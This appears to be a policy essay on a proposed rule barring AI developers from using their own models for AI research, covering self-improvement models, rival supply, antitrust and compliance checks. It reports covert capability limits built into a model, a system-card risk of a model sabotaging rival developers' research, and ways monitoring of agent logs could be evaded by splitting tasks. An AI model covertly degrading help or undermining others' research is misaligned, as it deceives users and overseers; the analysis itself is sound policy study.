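(effect of existing algorithms on new improvements) + (effect of capability on new improvements) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1,

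where each effect is an elasticity. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that the effect of existing knowledge alone is well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. If it were 0.4, for example, the loop through AI would have to contribute more than 0.6. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves this condition out. Even fully automated research can slow down if ideas get harder to find fast enough.

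The paper calculates from the available data that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra index point raised research productivity by at least 15%. It estimates the current gain at 9%, but finds that the gain has been rising lately and doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold determines whether the delay caused by the rule would stay fixed or grow. Below it, the long-run pace of progress depends on how fast companies add staff and chips. Weaker or later AI help with research would then set progress back by a fixed amount, but growth would eventually return to the same rate. Above the threshold, the delay would compound, as it does in the example. People who expect an imminent takeoff therefore have reason to expect a much longer delay from a supply lag than people who expect AI to remain an ordinary research tool.

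Cotra leans towards the view that the acceleration will compound, in which case a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cunningham and colleagues list several bottlenecks that could appear, including a shortage of human judgment where AI can do only part of the work, too few chips to run experiments or agents, and a lack of good data. METR says that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic reported early signs of such contributions.

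If computing power is the bottleneck, the rule might barely slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as driven by the computing power that companies use for experiments. In that model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of models' time horizons, while a change of accelerator has no effect. The paper acknowledges that its central assumption is contestable and that it excludes a takeoff through software alone, which is the scenario most supporters of the rule worry about.

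#### When the loop passes through two companies

The model in Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) is more relevant to the cross-use version, because it includes several developers and a delay. Burtsev borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and defines it as χa/σ. Here a is how much a more capable model raises research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives review, testing and integration into the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if the number is above 1, and its effect dies away if the number is below 1.

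More staff or chips can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress such as METR found at Anthropic does not prove that improvements are amplifying themselves. A self-amplifying process may also be too slow at first for anyone to notice. The number can fall back below 1 as a line of research runs out of discoveries.

Much as in the two-developer example, a longer delay before developers can use an improvement in their research limits how fast gains can amplify, but doesn't change whether they do. However productive the research, the rate of amplification can't exceed ln(R)/τ, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the delay. With R at 1.5, the maximum rate is about 6.8% a month for a six-month cycle and about 4.5%, a third lower, for a nine-month cycle.

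For several developers, Burtsev replaces the single number with a table showing how much each gains from its own improvements and from the others'. The industry can amplify its gains even when no single company does. Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own models and gain another 0.5 from each other's. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they reach 1.2, which is enough to sustain it. Internal model transparency and other sharing rules are therefore a concern, because they would strengthen the links between companies.

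Burtsev doesn't model a ban on own use, but the same equations can represent one by setting each developer's gain from its own models to zero. With two developers, the combined number is then the square root of the product of what each gains from the other. If a rival's model is as useful as one's own and both numbers are 1.2, the combined number is also 1.2 and the amplification continues. If a rival's model is only 80% as useful, the combined number falls to 0.96 and the amplification stops. A small loss from switching to a rival's model could therefore stop the amplification if the number starts just above the threshold of 1, but would only slow it if the number starts far above.

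### Projections for the milder rules

The most specific forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might become automated. Lifland reports that, in this model, Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff.

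The later milestone is delayed more because each generation of models has to wait again. The projections for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland calls this generous, since Amodei would exempt small improvements. The projections are also medians of very wide distributions. Gould and Bostock's figure for the delay to superintelligence, 126 days, is similar.

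In this model, postponing a training run slows progress much less. Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its researchers keep finding better methods during the wait and can use them when the run begins. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this effect.

The equation from the two-developer example shows that a lag cuts growth by a larger share when progress is faster. The AI Futures Project makes this point in favour of its age limit. A three-month lag cuts long-run growth by about 6% if models would otherwise improve at 2% a month, by 21% at 10% a month, and by 41% at 30% a month.

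Limits on computing power look stronger in the group's estimates. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They still think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to prepare a more lasting policy. Comparing this cap with a 60-to-90-day wait is somewhat unfair, because the cap is severe and a longer wait would delay progress more. elifland and romeo, who rate caps and lags about equally, would push for whichever proved much more feasible.

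None of these projections covers the cross-use version. If rivals supplied comparable models two or three months after finishing them, the projections for a 60-to-90-day wait would be a reasonable first guess, because in the example a lag has the same effect on long-run growth whether the model is a rival's or the company's own. That guess would understate the slowdown if a rival's model worked less well in another company's hands, or if the leader made much better use of its tools than its rivals did, and overstate it if companies could use each other's best models within days. All the projections come from people who want to slow AI down, although they have also published figures suggesting that several popular ways of slowing it would have little effect.

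### When the restriction ends

A slowdown gains less time if progress jumps when the slowdown ends. People who study AI policy call the potential for such a jump an overhang. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an overhang exists to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. For a restriction to lead to faster progress later, it must end suddenly or be evaded, and progress must then be able to largely catch up with where it would have been without the restriction.

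The usual worry about limits on training compute is that they create an overhang. If companies keep buying chips that they aren't allowed to use for training, they can start a far larger training run once the limit is lifted. An anti-dogfooding rule should create a smaller overhang because it leaves the chips in use. Companies would also keep training and releasing better models, so the public would not face a sudden leap after a long pause.

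When the rule ended, developers could switch to better research tools. In the example with a three-month lag, suppose the rule ends after ten months. A's researchers have been using a version of B's model with about 19 points and can now use their own, which has about 29. A's monthly gain rises at once from about 2.9 points to 3.9, or by a third. But A doesn't immediately reach the 44.4 points it would have had without the rule, because nobody has done the research needed to get there. If B supplied its models without a lag, ending the rule would barely change A's monthly gain, since the two companies' models would be within 2 points of each other.

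A real company that expected the rule to be repealed might train a model especially for AI research, keep it from its rivals and start using it as soon as the rule ended. It could also save up ideas that were too laborious to try with a rival's model. The nine-month age limit would leave a larger stock of better tools than a 60-day wait, and even more if models were improving quickly when the limit ended.

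The timing of the repeal also matters. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that if a pause ends before the most dangerous period, people may have no more time during that period than they would have had without the pause, and possibly less. Since nobody knows in advance when that period will come, the essay argues for limits that a regulator can tighten or loosen, rather than a complete stop. A regulator could lift an anti-dogfooding rule gradually by first letting developers use their own models that are at least nine months old, then lowering the minimum age a month at a time.

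## Would rival developers supply each other?

The cross-use version of the rule would slow research only slightly if a developer could replace its own model with a good one from another developer. But the companies that make the best models sell them under contracts that forbid customers from using them to build competing models. Anthropic has publicly enforced its ban twice, by cutting off OpenAI's access in 2025 and by building limits into a model in 2026.

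### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* prohibit customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's services agreement, with a defined exception, bars customers from using a model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. Google has a similar ban, according to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*.

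A rival model maker would probably break both clauses, even though Anthropic's depends on why a customer uses the service and OpenAI's depends on what the customer does with the output. For example, if Codex wrote part of the program that trains the next Claude, Anthropic would be using OpenAI's output to develop a competing model.

But a company can waive its own clause, and under the cross-use version each developer would want something from the others, so some would probably make deals. Rivals already sell each other equally important things. Google, which makes Gemini, designs some of the chips Anthropic uses to run Claude, as Willison notes in his post on Anthropic's investor video. Meta trains its own models, but its engineers have used Claude Code and Codex.

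A less encouraging case came in August 2025, when Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude after finding that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said it was no surprise that OpenAI's staff used such a popular tool, but called it "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI replied that it used Claude for safety work and industry-standard benchmarking. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, adds that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools.

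OpenAI's engineers wanted a rival's model even though they had their own, which suggests that developers would buy from each other if they could. But Anthropic ended OpenAI's access just before OpenAI's biggest launch of the year, and a company that had to rely on a rival's model for its research would have to plan for a similar cutoff.

### Anthropic's limits on Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the 319-page system card that Fable would deliberately give worse help to anyone trying to develop a frontier language model.

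Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the original passage. When Fable's safeguards detected such a request, they could rewrite the user's prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction (steering) or apply a small amount of extra training that changed its behaviour. Anthropic would not tell the user. Fable openly handed flagged requests about hacking and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it would keep answering requests of this kind itself, only less well. Some press reports described the hidden limits as a silent switch to the older model, which the original passage explicitly ruled out. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

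Ready (2026), a programmer who runs a small travel website and trains some of its ranking models himself, drew attention to the passage in a post. He pointed out that a customer who got a bad answer could not tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden limit had taken effect. He feared that such limits would affect ordinary software companies, because they now use methods that only AI laboratories used a few years ago.

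Others objected more strongly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calling the policy "appalling" and "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such abilities slows science. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (Understanding AI) reports that critics also worried academics could no longer test the model properly.

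Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, as WIRED first reported. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be targeted more narrowly and released sooner with few false alarms. It called choosing the hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests in its apps would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and software that called Fable directly would get a refusal with a reason.

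But Anthropic kept the limits themselves (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China*, 2026). Willison would have preferred the company to drop them entirely.

The fallback, Opus 4.8, is a much weaker research tool. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable scores 29.3% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a difficult software engineering test, and Opus 4.8 scores 13.4%. On SWE-bench Pro, an easier coding test, they score 80% and 69.2%. A rival that could buy Fable only with these safeguards would lose much of Fable's advantage on the tasks they caught, but could still use it for the many coding jobs they let through.

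Anthropic said in the revised card that it imposed the limits because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic also told Fortune that its terms already prohibited building competitors and that it did not want foreign adversaries to catch up. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks hiding the limits was a serious mistake but that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, even if some of those reasons are purely competitive.

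Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, because the same limits protect both the public and Anthropic's lead. The safety motive would also remain if Anthropic were barred from using Mythos in its own research, because it could still believe that a less careful company shouldn't have the model.

Lambert proposes in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that academics and nonprofit researchers get access without the limits. That would meet many of the objections, but it would not lift the limits for OpenAI or Google, whose access the cross-use version depends on.

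### What a buyer would risk

A developer that does its research with a rival's model has to send its code, bugs and experimental results to the rival's servers. Someone who read a few weeks of this traffic could learn a lot about the developer's next model, including which ideas had failed. The seller could promise not to read the traffic, but its safeguards would still have to process it. To detect hacking, for instance, Anthropic screens all of Fable's traffic with a probe that examines the model's internal activity, then passes anything suspicious to a second model. A seller could keep its researchers away from such systems, but the buyer would have to trust that it had.

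A cloud company could run the model so that the seller never saw the requests. But the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also develop AI models. The seller could also install the model on the buyer's chips, but then it would have to trust a competitor with the weights, its most valuable asset.

A developer that buys access to a rival's model also risks being accused of distillation, which means training its own models on the rival's outputs. Meta limited its engineers' use of Claude Code and Codex in 2026 for this reason. According to The Decoder, which summarises internal documents obtained by The Information, Meta wanted to keep the tools' outputs out of its training data and temporarily halted some work. A memo warned of serious escalations with partner companies if outputs got into that data. Company policy barred engineers from using AI outputs to create test tasks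 or analyse code. Meta said only that it has clear rules for responsible use.

Accusations of distillation are common enough to make this caution reasonable. Elon Musk admitted in April that his company xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and it later accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack. An honest buyer with thousands of agents working all day could easily produce that many exchanges, so a supplier could not tell from volume alone that the buyer was honest.

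A contract could allow a rival's model to write code but forbid training on its answers, though some research uses fall between the two. If Claude graded the next GPT's attempts during reinforcement learning, GPT would learn to produce what Claude rates highly, which is close to distillation even if no text by Claude enters the training data. A cautious buyer would therefore keep the rival's model away from data and grading, and get less help from it than from an equally good model of its own.

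Meta responded by building its own coding assistant, MetaCode, which also reduces its costs. Under the cross-use version, Meta could use MetaCode for its apps but not for its AI research, so it could no longer avoid the problem this way.

A supplier's model might also work against the buyer. Anthropic lists Claude undermining research at other well-resourced developers among the risks of releasing Fable, though it thinks Claude is unlikely to have goals that would lead to this. In its tests, models tended to view Anthropic more favourably than other frontier developers, but not enough to be inclined to sabotage them. Anthropic describes the relevant checks as very lightweight, and it can monitor its models much less well at other companies than at its own. It counts its contractual ban and Fable's limits as protections against this risk, and the cross-use version would need sellers to remove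 both.

A government can stop even a willing developer from supplying its rivals. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models until July. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons, and notes that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Under the cross-use version, a similar order could halt research at every company that relied on the model, while its developer might be using another company's model.

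### What a seller would gain by refusing

Suppose that, under the cross-use version, the two invented developers, A with 10 capability points and B with 5, can each choose whether to supply the other. A developer whose rival refuses gains only the 1 point a month it can make by hand. After ten months they would have the following points.

| | B supplies A | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A supplies B** | A 38.5, B 36.7 | A 20, B 30 |
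| **A refuses** | A 30, B 15 | A 20, B 15 |

If A cared only about its own progress, it would have no reason to refuse to supply B. If B supplies A, A ends up with 38.5 points if it supplies B in return and 30 if it refuses, because supplying B improves B's model, which A is using. If B refuses, A ends up with 20 points either way.

But if A cares about its lead, it should refuse to supply B whatever B does. Refusing leaves A 15 points ahead instead of about 2 if B supplies A, and 5 points ahead instead of 10 behind if B refuses. B should refuse for the same reason. A swap would also be hard to arrange, because A would gain much more capability than under mutual refusal but lose most of its lead. B would have to offer money or something else that A values.

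Real companies want progress, a lead over their rivals, and revenue. Developer A has less reason to refuse to sell to its rival B if a third developer would sell to B instead, because A would lose the sale without holding B back much. Developers are therefore more likely to supply each other when several of them have models of similar quality. If one model is far better than the rest, its maker has the most to gain by withholding it.

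A seller could also discourage a rival by raising the price instead of refusing to sell, but the increase might have to be large. A company with 1,000 researchers who each used $600 of model output a day, roughly what OpenAI's median researcher uses, would pay about $150 million for 250 working days. Meta expects to spend billions on internal AI use in 2026, so doubling such a bill would probably not deter Meta.

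Serving a weaker version would be cheaper and harder to notice, and the first limits on Fable show that a company can build one. Outsiders learned of those limits so quickly only because Anthropic announced them. A seller could instead deliver each new model a few months late, and even a short lag could slow the buyer more than switching models would.

Sellers might also stop trying to make their models good at AI research. A company that could no longer use this skill itself might decide that training it into a model mainly helped competitors. Sellers would keep improving general coding ability, which other customers pay for, but designing AI chips or running a huge training job takes specialised skill. Anthropic's estimate that its limits would affect 0.03% of traffic suggests that few customers ask for help with such work, though demand would be higher if contracts allowed rivals to ask.

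### What the law would have to supply

US antitrust law would not normally force a developer to sell to a rival. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that even a monopolist is generally free to choose whom it deals with. There are narrow exceptions, such as *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a large ski company ended a long and profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival. A developer that had supplied a competitor for years and then stopped might face a similar claim, but a lawsuit would be a slow and uncertain way for the competitor to secure a research tool.

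The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator and articles published by Brookings have proposed a duty for AI companies to serve customers on the same terms, as railways and telephone networks have long had to do. Such a duty would most clearly protect a startup that builds an application on Claude and fears that Anthropic will favour its own version.

A law requiring developers to treat customers equally might not cover sales to rival model makers. A ban on building competing models applies to every customer, so a developer could argue that it treats them all alike. The law would have to state that a developer may not refuse service, weaken it or charge more because a customer competes in AI research.

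Regulators would also lack the usual way to check that a seller is treating its rivals fairly. When a telephone company has to treat rivals fairly, a regulator can check whether they get the same service as the company's own retail business. Under the cross-use version, the seller's own AI researchers would not be using its model. A regulator could compare the service with what a bank's programmers get, but rival developers would ask for help with work that banks rarely do, such as a training run on 100,000 chips. If a model had not been released, there would be no customers to compare, so the law would need a separate rule on whether developers must sell unreleased models.

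A supply law would also have to name the companies that may buy, limit prices and delays, and prevent the seller's researchers from seeing the buyer's traffic. It would have to override the contract clauses on competing models, while probably keeping a ban on distillation, and specify whether grading counts as distillation.

#### Agreements between rivals

Developers might prefer to settle these matters among themselves, but Felstead explains why that is legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat some as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are the standard example.

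If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to sell one another research tools, a court could well see this as a limit on output or a joint refusal to deal. The case is less clear if each agreed to stop using its own models for AI research, because that restricts how the companies work rather than what they sell. The purpose would still be to slow the development of new products, as with the coordinated pause that Felstead discusses.

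Good intentions might not protect developers from antitrust liability. Felstead cites a case where engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, and suits by states, which need not follow the federal government's lead.

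Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make an agreement work, but they also make it easier to prove because they are evidence of what the companies agreed. Felstead finds it more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, but one company's result would still restrict another's output, so a court might see coordination.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so the law might punish developers for jointly adopting a rule meant to make AI safer, yet allow a developer acting alone to refuse to sell to a rival for purely selfish reasons.

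A government mandate would change this, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution to the legal problem of a pause, but thinks it is unlikely soon. The same reasoning applies to an anti-dogfooding law, but only to conduct the law requires. If Congress barred developers from using their own models to speed up their research, and the companies then privately agreed not to supply each other, the law would not excuse that agreement. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have also opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, which Felstead wants to cover safety agreements. Such guidance could reassure companies that want to cooperate, but it could not force a company to sell to its rivals.

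### If nobody has to supply

If every leading developer refused to supply its rivals, the cross-use version would come close to banning AI help in frontier research. In the two-developer example, A would gain 10 points in ten months, compared with about 34 without the rule. That might please people who want a large slowdown, but the slowdown could largely end if one good supplier decided it needed the money and started selling to rivals.

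Developers could use open-weight models instead of going back to working by hand. These may be about 13 index points behind a leading company's best internal model, but a company can run one on its own chips, so no competitor can see its code or cut it off. Many open licences also allow uses that commercial contracts forbid. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and The Next Web reports that American companies increasingly choose DeepSeek's because they are cheap. If American developers used Chinese models for frontier research, they would depend on models whose training they cannot inspect.

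The two largest developers might instead supply only each other. They would avoid most of the slowdown, while smaller companies would have to rely on open-weight models. The two could then end up far ahead of everyone else, even though the rule was meant to stop any one company from pulling ahead.

### If everyone has to supply

A duty to supply would prevent that, but it would speed up the companies that are behind. In the example, B ends up about 6 points higher under full exchange than it would without a rule. If there were a dozen smaller developers, all of them would get the best available tool. Anthropic's stated fear about companies without comparable safeguards applies here.

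Congress could limit the duty to American buyers, but models already reach buyers their makers refuse to serve. Chinese developers buy access to Claude through resellers, sometimes for a tenth of the official price. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Fable's limits may make it nearly impossible for these developers to use Fable to speed up their own model development. To supply OpenAI properly, Anthropic would have to switch off those limits for OpenAI's accounts. If stolen or resold, such an account would be worth much more than an ordinary one.

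The law could limit the duty to buyers that meet a standard for security and safety testing. This would answer Anthropic's objection about careless rivals and make leaks less likely. But a regulator would have to judge which developers are careful enough, and any company that failed would be left with only open-weight models.

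## How could compliance be checked?

To enforce a full bar, an inspector would have to find out which models a company has, who uses them, for what, and whether that work counts as AI research. Customers, journalists and rivals notice when a model is released, but they may never hear of one that only the company's staff use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about a system to show that a law covers it, but often can't demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

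A list of internal models would also go out of date quickly. Developers keep a released model fairly stable because customers build products on it, but they can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to other models and split it into variants for different teams. Kwon and Casper warn that many small changes can add up to a very different system even if no single change looks important. This would matter less under a full bar than under a waiting period, because the developer could not use any variant for research, whatever its date, but the inspector would still have to know that the variants exist.

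Finding out who used a model is easier, since staff have to log in. But agents now start other agents, so the records have to link each agent's work to the person or team that started it.

### What would count as AI research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI R&D into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing experiments includes writing code and producing datasets. (Their definition also covers safety research, which a drafter might exempt.)

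An engineer who asks Claude to fix Anthropic's billing system isn't speeding up AI research, so the rule would allow it. The answer is less clear if the bug is in a program that schedules jobs for both the billing system and the training cluster. An inspector could settle such cases by checking where the finished code runs, without asking what the engineer intended. The fix would be illegal if the training cluster used it. Companies would then have a reason to keep billing and training software separate, which would cost them money but make inspection simpler.

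Work on chip efficiency is harder to classify. Suppose Claude rewrites a routine so that it runs in 10% less time on Anthropic's chips. Serving customers becomes cheaper, but so does every training run that uses the routine, as if Anthropic had bought 11% more chips. Amodei considers such work unremarkable, and one improvement of this size probably is, but ten in a row would make the chips almost three times as fast. Keeping separate routines for customers wouldn't solve the problem, because reinforcement learning also runs the model many times to produce attempts. An inspector could forbid any routine that ends up in training, or allow efficiency work and accept that the developer's own model would still speed up its research in this way. The stricter ruling is easier to check and fits the purpose of the rule better, but companies would resist it more.

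The rule would have to forbid a developer from using Claude to write synthetic training data for the next Claude, such as a million worked mathematics problems, because this helps build its successor about as directly as a model can. The developer could not easily use a rival's model instead, because of contractual bans on distillation. But the ban can't cover everything Claude has written, since the public web now contains a great deal of its text. A workable ruling would forbid a developer to train on text that its models wrote at its request, or that it kept from its own customer service, and would exempt text it happened to collect from the web.

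Developers also use large models to train small ones, which are cheaper to run. The small model usually ends up weaker than the large one, so it doesn't advance the frontier, and an inspector could allow this after testing both. The permission would have to exclude cases where the small model matches or beats the large one, or where the developer uses it to start training the next large model, because the developer would then be using one of its own models to build a better one.

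The inspector could easily classify a fine-tuned copy of a rival's open-weight model if the law set a precise enough rule. The inspector could compare the copy's hash with that of the file the rival published, treating an exact match as the rival's model and anything else as the developer's own. This would be harsh on a company that had made only a trivial change, and the law would need an exception for compressing a model to fit on particular chips, which also changes the file. A more lenient law might allow further training up to a small share of the computing power used to train the original, but the inspector would have to check how much the developer had used.

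The law would have to count a subsidiary as part of its parent, or Anthropic could move its researchers into a new company and sell them Claude. Partial ownership is harder to handle. Google owns part of Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so a drafter would have to decide whether Claude counts as a rival's model when Google's researchers use it. AI developers also pay outside firms to write and grade training examples, and some of the people doing this work probably use a chatbot to work faster. If Anthropic bought examples that a contractor had produced with Claude, it would get the forbidden help without running Claude itself. It could require contractors to promise not to do this, but an inspector would have trouble checking thousands of people who work from home.

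### Why a literal ban would forbid ordinary training

Reinforcement learning requires a developer to use its own model, because the model is trained on its own scored attempts. A blanket ban on developers using their own models to make their models more capable would therefore outlaw this method. It would also stop a developer from resuming training from an earlier checkpoint, or from testing a half-trained model to see whether the training was working.

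The rule would therefore need an exemption for a model's part in its own training run, and that exemption would have to deal with grading. If a program checks the answers, no other model is involved. If an older Claude scores the attempts, its judgment shapes the new model and could pass on a flaw, which the rule is partly meant to prevent. But in some common methods a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, then trains on the improved versions. It would be strange to allow this while forbidding grading by an older model, which people have had longer to study. A drafter might adapt the age limit to allow grading by any model at least, say, nine months old.

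The exemption would also open a loophole, because the tasks in a training run can be real research. Anthropic already tests each new model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small model. If the company set thousands of such tasks during training and copied the best solutions into its own systems, the model would be doing AI research while officially only in training. To prevent this, the exemption would have to let the developer use the model's attempts only to adjust its weights. An inspector could compare the tasks in the training run with later changes to the company's code, although a solution might be hard to recognise once an engineer had rewritten it.

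### Records of model use

A company's servers can log every request to a model, the reply, and the files an agent opened or changed. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that a company can monitor agents continuously, which people would not accept. No team of inspectors could read all of this, so they would need a classifier, a model that sorts each session into AI research or other work. The AI Futures Project adds that AI auditors could protect trade secrets, because the company can wipe an auditor's memory after it gives its verdict.

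If forbidden use were rare, most of a classifier's flags could be false. Suppose staff and agents at a company start a million sessions a day, of which 1,000 break the rule. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 950 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Someone would have to review all the flags, and fewer than one in eleven would be a real breach.

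An inspector could detect routine violations without finding every breach, because a company that relied on its own model for research would leave traces in a large share of its records. If 1% of sessions broke the rule, a random sample of 500 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% did, the chance would be about 39%. Sampling would therefore catch a research department that ignored the rule, but could easily miss a few senior researchers who broke it occasionally.

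The records also leave out a lot. A request to make a function faster looks much the same whether the function calculates invoices or trains a model, so the classifier needs to know which project the code belongs to. A researcher could split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, or ask the model for ideas and carry them out by hand. Anthropic's researchers could also use the public version of Claude on their own laptops, which the company's internal records would not include.

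Controlling access would be simpler than judging the purpose of each session. The company could block its own models from the code repositories and computers its researchers use, and the inspector would check the settings. Chan and colleagues propose that companies list the actions their AI systems may take and the human approval each action needs, which they consider one of the more feasible measures to start with. A similar list could show whether any of a company's own models had permission to change training code or launch an experiment. It would not help with engineers who work on both products and training unless the company separated those jobs.

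### Accounts of computing power

An undeclared model has to run on chips. If an inspector knows how many chips a company has and how many chip-hours each declared task used, a large secret programme should show up as unaccounted-for chip-hours.

OpenAI's median researcher uses $600 of model output a day, so 1,000 such researchers would use $600,000 worth. If one chip costs $3 an hour, that would pay for about 8,300 chips running day and night. The true number is probably lower because OpenAI's prices include more than the cost of chips, but even a few thousand would be hard to hide from someone with full access to the accounts. By the same calculation, 20 researchers would need fewer than 170 chips, which a company with 100,000 could easily hide among its ordinary experiments.

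Inspectors also lack a good way to classify the computing hours they can see. Chan and colleagues would like companies to report how they divide computing power among kinds of research, but note that someone still has to develop systems to classify that use. A rise in the share used to run models for the company's own staff would suggest that AI was doing more of the research. It would not show whose research questions the models were answering, or whether the work was research, since lawyers and salespeople use the same servers.

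Kwon and Casper describe a trade-off between two kinds of limit. A limit based on a measured quantity, such as the total computing power a company uses to run a model internally, is hard to evade but may catch harmless work and miss dangerous work. A limit based on what the model does targets dangerous work more precisely, but regulators have to rely on what the company tells them. A full bar is almost entirely the second kind, and records of computing power can only help check whether the company's other records are complete.

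### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator embedded at an AI developer can ask a researcher why a model was running and compare the answer with the code. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have workspace at Anthropic, company equipment and access to its internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.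 Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

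Such redactions would harm a compliance check less than they harmed METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. In that assessment, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and state whether a finding depended on that evidence. An evaluator could likewise publish a verdict on whether a company had used its own model for research, even if some of the evidence was redacted. The public would still have to trust the evaluator on borderline cases, because a company would want to redact the details that decide them, such as what a piece of training code does. A delay in publication could matter more, because if a company broke a 14-day rule and the report came out three months later, the research would already be finished.

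METR's access to a private Anthropic report has already revealed uncertainty that the public version left out. The public risk report, released in August, described the speed-up that AI gave Anthropic's research as significant but still below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version. There, Anthropic put the speed-up just below two and thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speed-up did exceed two. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it made the company sound more certain than it was. A company's report that it had followed a ban on using its own model could mislead in the same way, especially if the company had decided every hard case in its own favour.

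#### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. He also considers METR too small for the job, and objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

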